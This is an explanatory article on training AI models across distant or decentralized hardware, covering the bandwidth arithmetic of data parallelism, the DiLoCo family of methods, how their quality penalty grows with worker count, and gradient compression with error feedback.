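# Low-communication and decentralized training of AI models

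## Why training normally needs fast links between chips

Low-communication training methods train one AI model on groups of chips that exchange little data with each other. In ordinary training of a large model, thousands of chips sit in one building or a few neighboring ones and exchange data every few seconds over very fast links. With low-communication methods, the groups can sit in different cities, or belong to different owners who connect over the ordinary internet. The best-known method, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), dates from 2023, and both large companies and small open projects have since built on it.

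### One training step

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training changes the parameters a little at a time, and *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large-scale training from the company Hugging Face, divides each change into three parts. In the forward pass, a chip runs a batch of text through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the model's layers to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the prediction error would change if each parameter changed. The optimizer then uses the gradient to update the parameters. Adam, a common optimizer, also takes up memory because it keeps two running figures for each parameter.

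The gradient therefore contains as many numbers as the model has parameters. Most of the trouble with slow links follows from this.

Training a large model takes more computation and memory than one chip can provide. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and training takes roughly six of them per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, applies this formula to Meta's LLaMA-3 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and gets 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A single Google TPU v5p chip running at half its peak speed would need about 870 years for that, while some 18,800 of them would need 17 days. Parameters, gradients and optimizer values also take up about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model, and an Nvidia H100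 chip holds only 80 gigabytes.

### Data parallelism

The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Each worker, a chip or group of chips with its own full copy of the model, computes a gradient from a different part of the batch. Before any worker updates its parameters, all of them average their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce. Each worker then applies the same average, so the copies stay identical, and the result is in principle the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch.

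The size of this exchange depends on the number of parameters and not on the amount of text. A worker that processes twice as many tokens per step computes for twice as long but sends exactly as much. How To Scale Your Model derives a simple condition from this. Communication can hide behind computation as long as the number of tokens per chip in each step exceeds the chip's speed divided by the bandwidth of its links:

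tokens per chip > (operations per second) ÷ (bytes per second)

For a TPU v5p, the minimum is 4.6 × 10^14 ÷ 1.8 × 10^11, or about 2,550 tokens per chip, which is easy to meet. With a home upload speed of 60 megabits (7.5 million bytes) per second, the minimum rises to about 61 million tokens per chip. DeepSeek used a batch of about that size for its entire cluster of 2,048 chips when it trained DeepSeek-V3. Developers cannot simply enlarge the batch to meet the minimum, because beyond a certain size, extra text improves the gradient very little.

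Large models also don't fit on a single chip, so engineers split the model itself. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI computing, describes what each kind of split requires. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and each chip passes its intermediate results to the next. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across chips, which must combine their results after every one or two multiplications, so developers use it only over the fastest links. Real training runs mix these methods. Falcon-180B, for example, used 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 4,096 chips (64 × 8 × 8).

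### Bandwidth and latency

The time an exchange takes depends on the link's bandwidth and latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second. Latency is the delay before the data starts to arrive, however small the message. The total time is roughly the latency plus the time to transmit the message, which is its size divided by the bandwidth.

Light in optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a signal crosses 4,800 kilometers in only 24 milliseconds, as Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) calculates. That delay is still far too long for tensor parallelism, because it requires long chains of small exchanges, each of which must finish before the next computation can begin. Latency hardly matters for data parallelism over the internet, where the obstacle is bandwidth. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training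 Undermine Compute Governance?*, modeled such runs and found no significant effect from latency, since sending the data takes several orders of magnitude longer than the signal's round trip.

Bandwidth varies greatly between different kinds of links. NVIDIA lists 3.6 terabytes per second per chip for the links inside its Rubin racks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes groups of eight chips with 160 gigabytes per second inside each group and 50 gigabytes per second between groups. The average American upload speed in April 2026 was 57 megabits per second, or about 7 megabytes per second, according to figures Rahman cites from the testing service Ookla.

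| Link | Bandwidth | Time to send 1 billion 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a rack, Nvidia Rubin | 3,600 GB/s | about 0.001 seconds |
| Inside a group of eight chips, DeepSeek-V3 | 160 GB/s | 0.025 seconds |
| Between groups, DeepSeek-V3 | 50 GB/s | 0.08 seconds |
| Average US upload | 0.007 GB/s | about 9 minutes |

Even the links in a good data center can be barely fast enough. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized blocks, and DeepSeek spread those blocks over many machines. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the resulting traffic would have taken about as long as the computation, so the engineers wrote scheduling software to run the two at the same time. Their chips, Nvidia's H800, had less than half the H100's bandwidth inside each group because Nvidia had reduced it to comply with regulations.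 *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives this lower bandwidth as the reason DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training.

Fast links are the main reason for developers to house their chips together. Rahman adds that one team can maintain all the hardware at a single site, and that chips sharing memory recover more easily when some of them fail.

### A large model over a home connection

How badly would ordinary data parallelism do on the internet? Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the case of a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, on a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 15,360 sequences of about 4,100 tokens, or 63 million tokens per batch. The rest is multiplication and division:

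- Number of updates: 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per update ≈ 235,000.
- Data per update: 671 billion numbers × 32 bits × 2 ≈ 42.9 trillion bits. The 2 is there because each worker sends its gradient and then receives the average.
- Time per update: 42.9 trillion bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or a little over 8 days.
- Total: 235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 1.9 million days, or roughly 5,000 years.

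At its reported pace of 3.7 days per trillion tokens, DeepSeek's cluster took about 20 seconds per update. On the home connection, chips with the same total speed would spend about 0.003% of their time computing.

The figure is deliberately simplified. Home connections download faster than they upload, and using the American average download speed of 310 megabits per second lowers the total to about 3,200 years. A home computer also could not serve as the worker in the example, because a full copy of the model with its gradients and optimizer values would fill the memory of more than 130 H100s. Neither point makes the method practical. Adding workers would not help either, because each one would still have to send a whole gradient and receive a whole average at every update. The same arithmetic gives a limit on model size, which Epoch AI puts at about 600 million parameters for an exchange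 of under ten minutes on this link.

The calculation shows that savings are possible if the workers communicate less often, send less data, or spend less time waiting.

Exchanging results less often reduces the total communication time. If the workers exchanged results once every 500 updates, they would need 470 exchanges instead of 235,000. At 8.3 days each, these would take just under 11 years. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives the example of a smaller model that needs 4 seconds of computing per step and 60 seconds per exchange. With an exchange at every step, the chips compute for 4 of every 64 seconds, a utilization of 6.25%. Exchanging once every 500 steps raises utilization to 2,000 ÷ 2,060, or 97%.

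The messages can also be made smaller. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 cuts each exchange in the large example to about one day, and the 11 years to about 16 months. If workers keep computing during a transfer, they lose time only when the transfer takes longer than the computation. Engineers routinely do this inside data centers. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* explains that a chip can send the gradients of a model's last layers while it is still computing those of the earlier layers.

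These ways of reducing communication can make the finished model worse. Copies of the model drift apart between infrequent exchanges, lower-precision numbers make the average less exact, and a worker that keeps computing during a long transfer may be using out-of-date parameters. Whether a method is worth using depends on how much worse it makes the finished model.

### Distributed and decentralized training

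Two quite different groups want to train over long distances, and writers often use the same words for both. Kryś and colleagues propose to keep them apart. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a single run across several distant sites. In decentralized training, a community contributes the hardware and no central body coordinates the run. The second definition is strict, and as of mid-2025 no project fully met it, since even the open projects relied on some central coordination. In practice the dividing line is who owns the chips: decentralized training here means a run on hardware from many independent parties, whether or not a company organizes it. (Epoch AI calls both kinds decentralized, as its titles show.)

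Distributed training appeals to companies that cannot get enough electricity in one place. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest training runs at well over 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cited projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. In the United States, requests to connect a load above 200 megawatts to the grid were taking more than 55 months, according to Epoch AI's October 2025 article. Several smaller sites in different regions are easier to supply. Google had already split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia had tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

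Such companies can buy enough bandwidth to train across sites without low-communication methods, though these methods make doing so cheaper and simpler. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network, using ordinary data parallelism with an exchange at every update. The network would have to carry 6 million gigabits per second between neighboring sites. It would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and using it would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. Epoch still expected companies to prefer a single large campus wherever they could power one, because multiple sites require extra engineering and permits.

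Open projects run by start-ups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research have no giant data center or private fiber. They want to pool chips from many contributors and train open models, some of them collectively owned, that could compete with those of the largest companies. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent start-ups in the field had raised around $145 million, far less than one large data center costs. These projects have to use the existing public internet, so low-communication training is a precondition for their work.

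Both developments matter for compute governance, the attempt to regulate AI through the chips it requires. Many proposals assume that a large training run needs a large facility, which inspectors can find from its power use or from satellite images. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this physical detectability "the foundational premise of compute governance" and warns that it could erode within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. Limits on training compute and registration rules for large clusters depend directly on detectability, while export controls on chips raise the related question of whether many weaker or scattered chips can replace a concentrated supply of the best ones. The policy question is whether a developer could assemble enough computing power from small, inconspicuous sites to train a model that such rules are meant to cover, how much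 extra money and time this would take, and how much worse the model would be.

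## Training apart and merging occasionally: DiLoCo and its descendants

To exchange results less often, workers can train their own copies of the model for many steps and merge them only occasionally. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea back to 1993 and lists several names under which researchers have reinvented it. The best-known version is federated averaging (2017), which suits data that has to stay on people's own devices. A server sends out the current model, and each device takes several steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves every parameter a little way against its gradient. The server averages the resulting models. Researchers also call this procedure local SGD.

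In later work, the server treats the average change as if it were a gradient and uses a second, "outer" optimizer to determine how far to move, instead of adopting the average as the new model. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, adapted this scheme to language models. It typically exchanges results every 500 steps, whereas most earlier methods did so at least every 20.

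### How DiLoCo works

One round of DiLoCo has five parts:

1. Every worker copies the shared parameters, θ.
2. Each worker takes H inner steps on its own share of the data, using AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimizer.
3. Each worker subtracts its final parameters from the shared ones. The difference is its pseudo-gradient: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k, for k workers.
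5. The outer optimizer, SGD with Nesterov momentum, updates a running total v of past pseudo-gradients and then the shared parameters:

v(new) = μ × v(old) + Δ

θ(new) = θ − η × (Δ + μ × v(new))

Here η is the outer learning rate, μ is the momentum, and v starts at zero. The exchange in part 4 is as large as in ordinary data parallelism but happens only once every H steps. Each worker keeps its own AdamW optimizer state, which it neither sends nor resets. With η = 1 and μ = 0, the outer step becomes plain averaging. With H = 1 and plain SGD as the inner optimizer, the method becomes ordinary data parallelism.

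If a parameter has a shared value of 10 and two workers end the interval at 8 and 9, their pseudo-gradients are 2 and 1, which average 1.5. Plain averaging would set the shared value to 8.5. With the settings that Douillard and colleagues chose, η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, the running total becomes 1.5 and the outer step is 0.7 × (1.5 + 0.9 × 1.5) = 1.995. The new shared value is 8.005, close to the 8 reached by the worker that moved further.

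Momentum amplifies movement in a consistent direction and damps reversals, as can be seen in the second round. If the average pseudo-gradient is 1.5 again, v rises to 2.85 and the step grows to about 2.85, which takes the parameter to 5.16. Plain averaging would have taken it to 7. If the average is instead −1.5, the old and new movements nearly cancel in v, and the parameter moves back by only 1.14. If the same average repeated every round, the steps would approach 0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 7 times its size.

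One reason to move the shared model further than the workers' average is that averaging shrinks the update. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) measured the angle between different workers' pseudo-gradients and found them close to perpendicular for much of the training. The average of eight mutually perpendicular movements of equal length is about a third as long as each of them (1 ÷ √8). A larger outer step makes up for some of the lost distance.

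Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* that a larger outer learning rate can compensate for an inner rate that is too small, though not for one that is too large, and that the best outer rate is sometimes above 1. Momentum plays a similar role, and the Nesterov form reduces the error from drift between workers as the number of rounds grows. They also discuss the known error bound for plain local SGD with R rounds of H steps on M workers. It has three terms, which shrink in proportion to 1/(RH), 1/√(MRH) and 1/(H^(1/3) × R^(2/3)). The first two depend on the total number of steps, RH, just as in ordinary training. The third comes from drift and, for a fixed total, grows with the cube root of H, so going from H = 1 to H = 500 makes it about eight times as large. These proofs assume that the error is a convex function, one with a single valley,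 which is not true of language models. The case for DiLoCo's particular outer optimizer is therefore mainly empirical. Douillard and colleagues tried plain SGD and Adam in the outer step, and both did worse than Nesterov momentum.

### The first experiments

The 2023 experiments used models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters, which were small even then. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. In the main test, a 150-million-parameter model first trained normally for 24,000 steps. Eight workers then trained it for 64,000 steps each, with H = 500 and therefore only 128 exchanges. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of data and compute reached 15.30, and a single worker with an eighth of the compute reached 16.23. A single worker that took eight times as many steps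 did best, at 14.72, but needed eight times as long.

Douillard and colleagues also varied the interval between exchanges and found that exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Giving each worker text on different subjects made little difference to the final result. However, the experiment favored the method in two ways. The team tuned the outer optimizer but not the inner settings, so the data-parallel run may not have performed as well as it could. Each additional worker also brought its own data and computation. Going from 8 workers to 64 multiplied the computation by eight and improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

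Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, repeated the main experiment at the start-up Prime Intellect and published their code. Their 150-million-parameter model trained from scratch with eight workers and reached 13.73, against 13.68 for data parallelism. DiLoCo had pulled ahead of the data-parallel run in the original experiment, but here it only drew level at the very end. With a model of 1.1 billion parameters and four workers, DiLoCo fell behind:

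| Method, 1.1 billion parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| One worker, a quarter of the computing | 11.85 |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 500 steps | 11.14 |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 125 steps | 10.76 |
| Ordinary data parallelism | 10.52 |

The team also ran the 1.1-billion-parameter model across Canada, Finland and two American states, over connections of 127 to 935 megabits per second. The workers computed for about 67 minutes at a time and then exchanged results for five minutes, or 6.9% of the total time. This was good evidence that the method could run on ordinary internet links between data centers.

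The OpenDiLoCo team had reservations about the computing DiLoCo wastes. DiLoCo learns slowly at first, and adding workers does not speed up this early phase as it does in data parallelism. With eight workers and half the usual number of steps, the model was significantly worse than a data-parallel one. In the abstract of the workshop version of *OpenDiLoCo*, the team concluded that DiLoCo could be effective in specific scenarios but was "not necessarily a low-communication replacement" for the standard method.

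### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo with H = 100 cuts total traffic by a factor of 100. It doesn't reduce peak traffic, because at the end of each interval every worker must send a number for every parameter at once and wait for the exchange to finish. To keep waiting down to 5% of the time, the workers must finish the exchange in about the time of five inner steps. The link then sits idle for the next hundred steps, so a developer would have to pay for a fast connection that is rarely used.

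Streaming DiLoCo (2025) makes three changes to DiLoCo. The first is to divide the model into fragments of three layers each and stagger their exchanges. Workers still exchange each fragment about every 100 steps. A 1-billion-parameter model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so workers exchange one about every 12 steps, and each message is an eighth of the size.

The second change is to keep computing during the transfer. A worker sends its pseudo-gradient for a fragment and continues training for a few steps. When the average arrives, the worker calculates the outer step from it and blends the result with its own parameters, which have changed in the meantime. Weighting the two equally worked well. In tests by Douillard and colleagues with a 500-million-parameter model, transfers lasting up to ten steps raised the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) by less than 0.2%. They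 recommend no more than five steps, since longer overlaps save hardly any more time.

The third change is to send each number in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, which keep only its direction and rough order of magnitude. The receiving worker adds the numbers up in 32 bits. Using 4-bit numbers did no visible harm, whereas leaving some values out altogether (sparsification) did.

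A simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model estimates how much each change contributes. The figures are the bandwidth needed between two sites, in gigabits per second, for the chips to spend half or 95% of their time computing.

| Method (H = 100 for DiLoCo) | 50% utilization | 95% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 184 | 391 |
| DiLoCo | 3.0 | 49 |
| With fragments | 2.4 | 11 |
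| With fragments and overlap | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit numbers | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Plain DiLoCo cuts traffic a hundredfold, but at 95% utilization it needs only about eight times less bandwidth than data parallelism. The full method needs about 350 times less than data parallelism.

Streaming DiLoCo matched the quality of data parallelism in real training runs, at least with two workers. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.45 with either method. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, the runs would take an estimated 1,097 hours and just under 9 hours, respectively. With four workers, Streaming DiLoCo's loss rose to 2.47, and on a shorter run of 25 billion tokens it was 2.73, compared with 2.67 for data parallelism.

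The three changes depend on each other more than the simulation suggests. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the overlap but without fragments. Training broke down within about 900 steps at H = 100 and within about 500 at H = 30. When only a few layers at a time receive an out-of-date update, the rest of the model apparently keeps training stable.

Fragments also reduce how much of the chips' own memory DiLoCo needs. DiLoCo stores the last shared parameters and the outer momentum alongside the usual parameters and optimizer values, which increases the memory needed by two-thirds. With fragments, a worker can keep most of this extra data in ordinary computer memory and fetch each piece when it is due to be synchronized. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the extra use of the chips' own memory falls to about 2%.

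Companies with several data centers can easily provide these bandwidths, but home connections still can't. Douillard and colleagues estimate that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need about 4 gigabits per second for nearly full utilization, some 70 times the average American upload speed.

### The penalty for more workers

Most of these results come from small models and few workers. Charles and colleagues ran the most systematic test of what happens as both increase. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight workers. Each model saw 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. The workers divided a fixed amount of text, so adding workers added no data or computing, which makes this a stricter test than the one in 2023. The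 team tuned the learning rates and batch size in each case and kept H at 30. They then fitted curves to the results and used the curves to choose settings for two larger models, of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Loss, data parallelism | DiLoCo, 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
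| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

Adding workers makes the model worse, but the effect is smaller for larger models. With eight workers, the gap with data parallelism falls from 3.9% at 35 million parameters to 1.1% at 2.4 billion. DiLoCo with one worker saves no communication but still beats data parallelism, because the outer step improves the optimizer. This also helps explain the good results with two workers. A developer with a single data center could benefit from the outer step in the same way.

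Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to data parallelism as models grow. For a model with N parameters, their fitted loss is about 18.129 × N^(−0.0953) for data parallelism, 19.762 × N^(−0.0992) for DiLoCo with four workers and 21.051 × N^(−0.1018) for DiLoCo with eight. The DiLoCo curves start higher but fall faster, dropping below the data-parallel curve at about 4 billion parameters with four workers and about 10 billion with eight.

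With four workers, the gap was still 0.3% at 4 billion parameters and at 10 billion, although the curves predict a small lead for DiLoCo there. The two largest models used predicted settings rather than carefully searched ones, which may account for some of the difference. But the gap's steady shrinking is well established only up to 2.4 billion parameters, and the prediction for eight workers remains untested.

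The study's results are encouraging for large-scale use of DiLoCo. The best outer learning rate hardly depends on model size, so developers can find it using a small model. Longer intervals between merges do less harm in larger models. DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches than data parallelism does, which lets more chips work at once. Training on 4 or 16 times as much text barely changed how the two methods compared.

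### From loss to computing cost

Making up a 1% difference in loss takes a good deal of compute, because loss falls slowly with scale. Epoch AI estimated from this study that going from one worker to eight is equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. It naively extrapolated that 10,000 workers would need 6 times as much compute as centralized training. The second figure follows from the first if every eightfold increase in workers multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, since 10,000 is about 8^4.43 and 1.5^4.43 is about 6.

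The fitted curve for data parallelism offers a check on Epoch AI's figure of 1.5. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.0477. Making up 1% of loss therefore takes about 23% more compute. To match data parallelism, eight workers need 2.2 times the compute at 35 million parameters, 1.4 times at 550 million and 1.25 times at 2.4 billion. (Compared with one-worker DiLoCo, which outperforms data parallelism, the last figure is about 1.4.) Four workers at 10 billion parameters need only about 6% more compute. Epoch AI's figure is therefore a fair average for the sizes in the study and probably too high for a large model.

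The figure for 10,000 workers is much shakier, because the study stops at eight. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, went up to 128 workers with a model of 178 million parameters and up to 64 with one of 512 million. They also used H = 30 and kept the total computing fixed. Applying the same conversion to their losses gives these multiples of the compute that data parallelism would need:

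| Workers | DiLoCo, 178 million parameters | DiLoCo, 512 million parameters | Epoch AI's extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 64 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| 128 | 24 | not run | 2.6 |

At eight workers, the two studies agree closely with each other and with Epoch AI. With more workers, the penalty rises much faster than Epoch AI extrapolated. The larger model again has a smaller penalty at every point, but even its penalty is nearly sixfold at 64 workers, a level Epoch AI expected at 10,000.

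These are small models, and the conversion becomes rough when the gaps are this wide. Horoi and colleagues also kept the total batch size fixed, so with 128 workers, each one had two sequences of text per step. A larger batch might have helped, since Charles and colleagues found that the best batch size rises with the number of workers. But the same problem would arise with a large model at 10,000 workers. If they split DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, each would get about one and a half sequences.

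Longer intervals between merges also make training less efficient, and home connections would require values of H far above 30. Horoi and colleagues found that eight workers with the 178-million-parameter model lost another 2% when H rose from 30 to 240, which raises the compute multiplier from 1.6 to about 2.5.

The penalty therefore depends heavily on what the workers are. A worker can be an entire data center, and a company that trains across four or eight of them gives up little. But nobody has measured the penalty for a large model trained on a network of thousands of separate machines, each with its own copy. Existing measurements suggest it would be more than 6 times for plain DiLoCo, though it could be less if the advantage of size continues.

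### Better timing and better merging

Two methods from 2026 try to reduce the penalty without extra traffic. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the interval during training. The learning rate normally falls over a run, so the workers take smaller steps, drift apart more slowly and can go longer between merges. After each interval, AutoLoCo calculates how far the workers have moved on average and how much of that movement remains after averaging. Nearly all of it remains in the earlier example, with pseudo-gradients of 2 and 1, but none would with 2 and −2. If both measures look normal for the run so far, AutoLoCo tries a longer interval. If the workers have scattered, it shortens the next one.

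A longer interval also means that each pseudo-gradient sums up more training, so AutoLoCo lowers the momentum and raises the outer learning rate to match. In a test with four workers, varying the interval alone gave a slightly higher loss than ordinary DiLoCo (2.831 against 2.825), and adding only the momentum adjustment raised the loss further. With both adjustments, the loss fell to 2.812.

In the main test, eight workers trained a 215-million-parameter model for 50,000 steps. AutoLoCo made 73 exchanges and reached a loss of 2.784, while DiLoCo made 100 and reached 2.802. Data parallelism reached 2.723, so more than three-quarters of the gap between it and DiLoCo remained. AutoLoCo did better in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. In a test that fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on example conversations, DiLoCo ended with a loss of 0.911, AutoLoCo with 0.877 and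 data parallelism with 0.875. Their scores on a programming test were 15%, 23% and 26%, respectively. DiLoCo already cuts exchanges 500-fold, so a further reduction of a quarter matters little, and the gain in quality is the better reason to use AutoLoCo.

Horoi and colleagues changed how DiLoCo merges updates. They noticed that its outer step closely resembles model merging, in which developers combine several specialized versions of one model into a single model. Model merging has long suffered from interference, where the changes from one version cancel or swamp those from another. Interference gets worse with more versions and longer separate training, as it does in DiLoCo. The team therefore tried five merging methods in place of the simple average. Two that discard part of each update brought no benefit, and one made the model clearly worse. Iso-C worked best.

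Iso-C modifies the averaged update to each of the model's weight matrices. Each update is a sum of separate directions with different strengths, and a few strong directions usually dominate. Iso-C keeps the directions but sets all their strengths to the original average. Most of the improvement comes from weakening the dominant directions. Doing only that gave a loss of 2.894, compared with 2.889 for the full method and 2.950 for DiLoCo. Horoi and colleagues added Nesterov momentum and named the result IsoLoCo.

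IsoLoCo's advantage grows with the number of workers. With 64 workers and 512 million parameters, the loss was 2.716 for IsoLoCo and 2.863 for DiLoCo. By the earlier conversion, DiLoCo needs 5.8 times the compute to match data parallelism, and IsoLoCo needs 1.9 times. This slightly overstates the progress, because IsoLoCo is also a better optimizer with only one worker, and a centralized developer could use it too. To match its own single-worker result with 64 workers, IsoLoCo needs about 2.7 times the compute, and DiLoCo needs about 5.9 times.

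That is still a large improvement for a change that adds no communication. But it is smaller when workers synchronize less often, which is when home users would need it most. With eight workers, IsoLoCo's lead over DiLoCo shrank from 2.1% at H = 30 to 0.6% at H = 240. The lead was also smaller in the largest model tested, 1.2% at 1 billion parameters, partly because plain DiLoCo improves with size. For 32 workers or more, the best results came from combining IsoLoCo with a different inner optimizer, Muon, which evens out the strength of the update's directions at every inner step.

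## Sending less in each exchange: compressed gradients

Workers that merge rarely still have to send one number per parameter each time they merge. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at 32 bits per number, the message is 40 gigabytes and takes about an hour and a half to send at the average American upload speed. Developers can shrink the message by using fewer bits per number, by sending only the largest numbers, or by replacing each large matrix with a few columns and rows. All three methods distort the update, so developers often add a correction called error feedback.

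### Fewer bits, fewer entries or lower rank

Quantization rounds each number to one of a few allowed levels. Suppose four entries of an update are 0.83, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.41. At 32 bits each, they take 128 bits. Two bits can distinguish four levels, for example −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the entries become 0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.6. The message shrinks to 8 bits, a sixteenth of its original size, but rounding nearly triples the third entry.

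Four bits per number seem to be safe. Streaming DiLoCo uses them, and *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found no loss of quality at 4 bits with a 416-million-parameter model. At 2 bits, rounding to evenly spaced levels made that model much worse, while levels fitted to the distribution of the numbers did little harm. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) found that both 2 bits and 1 bit made quality unacceptably worse with a 2-billion-parameter model and simulated hardware failures. *SignMuon* (2026) presents a method that does work with 1 bit, in which each worker sends only the signs of the numbers in its update and a majority vote decides each sign. Methods of this kind can save at most a factor of 32, since each number needs at least one bit.

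Top-k sparsification sends only the k entries with the largest absolute values and treats the others as zero. With k = 2, the update above becomes 0.83, 0, 0 and −0.41. The worker must also send the positions of the entries it keeps, which limits the saving. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) sent about 3% of the entries in a test with a 512-million-parameter model. The final loss was much lower with the largest entries (2.70) than with random ones (2.98).

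Low-rank compression exploits patterns across a whole matrix. For example, an update might have the rows (2, 4, 6), (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). Multiplying the column (2, 1, 1) by the row (1, 2, 3) reproduces every entry except the last, which comes out as 3 instead of 4. This replaces nine numbers with six and introduces one error. The number of column-and-row pairs is the rank of the approximation. The saving is much larger for large matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-4 approximation, with four columns and four rows, has 32,768, or 512 times fewer.

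*PowerSGD* (Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2019) introduced a fast way to find these columns and rows. All workers begin with the same rows, and each multiplies its own gradient matrix by them to get new columns. The workers average the columns and use the result to calculate better rows, which they also average. Because each stage is a multiplication, averaging the small results gives the same answer as multiplying the averaged gradient. The workers can therefore use an ordinary all-reduce, and the amount of data each one receives hardly depends on the number of workers. PowerSGD matched the quality of uncompressed training in tests on convolutional networks and LSTMs, which are older designs than today's language models.

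### Error feedback

A parameter whose gradient is small but always has the same sign should move a long way over a full training run. Under top-k it may never move at all, because larger entries win every time. With error feedback, the worker stores whatever it did not send and adds it to the next update. Here is a worker that may send only one entry per round and whose update is always (5, 3, 2):

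| Round | Update plus stored remainder | Sent | Stored for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 2 | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 4 | 0, 6, 0 | 5, 0, 4 |
| 3 | 10, 3, 6 | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 6 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 8 | 0, 0, 8 | 5, 6, 0 |

The four updates add up to (20, 12, 8). The worker has sent (15, 6, 8) and still holds the rest. Without error feedback it would have sent (20, 0, 0).

Error feedback also works for rounding errors and for the part of a matrix that a low-rank approximation misses. *LoRDO* (2026) tested low-rank training on 16-million-parameter models and found error feedback essential at every rank. But *From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+* (2025) proves that PowerSGD can fail to converge even with error feedback. A worker can correct an old gradient error later because training produces a new gradient for the same parameters at every step. *Echo* (2026) points out that errors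 in the intermediate results passed between a model's layers can't be corrected this way, because the next layer uses each result only once.

The correction also arrives late. *SCAPE* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) switched a 345-million-parameter model from full gradients to only the largest 10% of entries partway through training. With AdamW, the gap in loss grew quickly and closed slowly. Many fairly large entries had to accumulate for several steps before they were large enough to send. By then they were both large and out of date, which distorted the optimizer's running averages.

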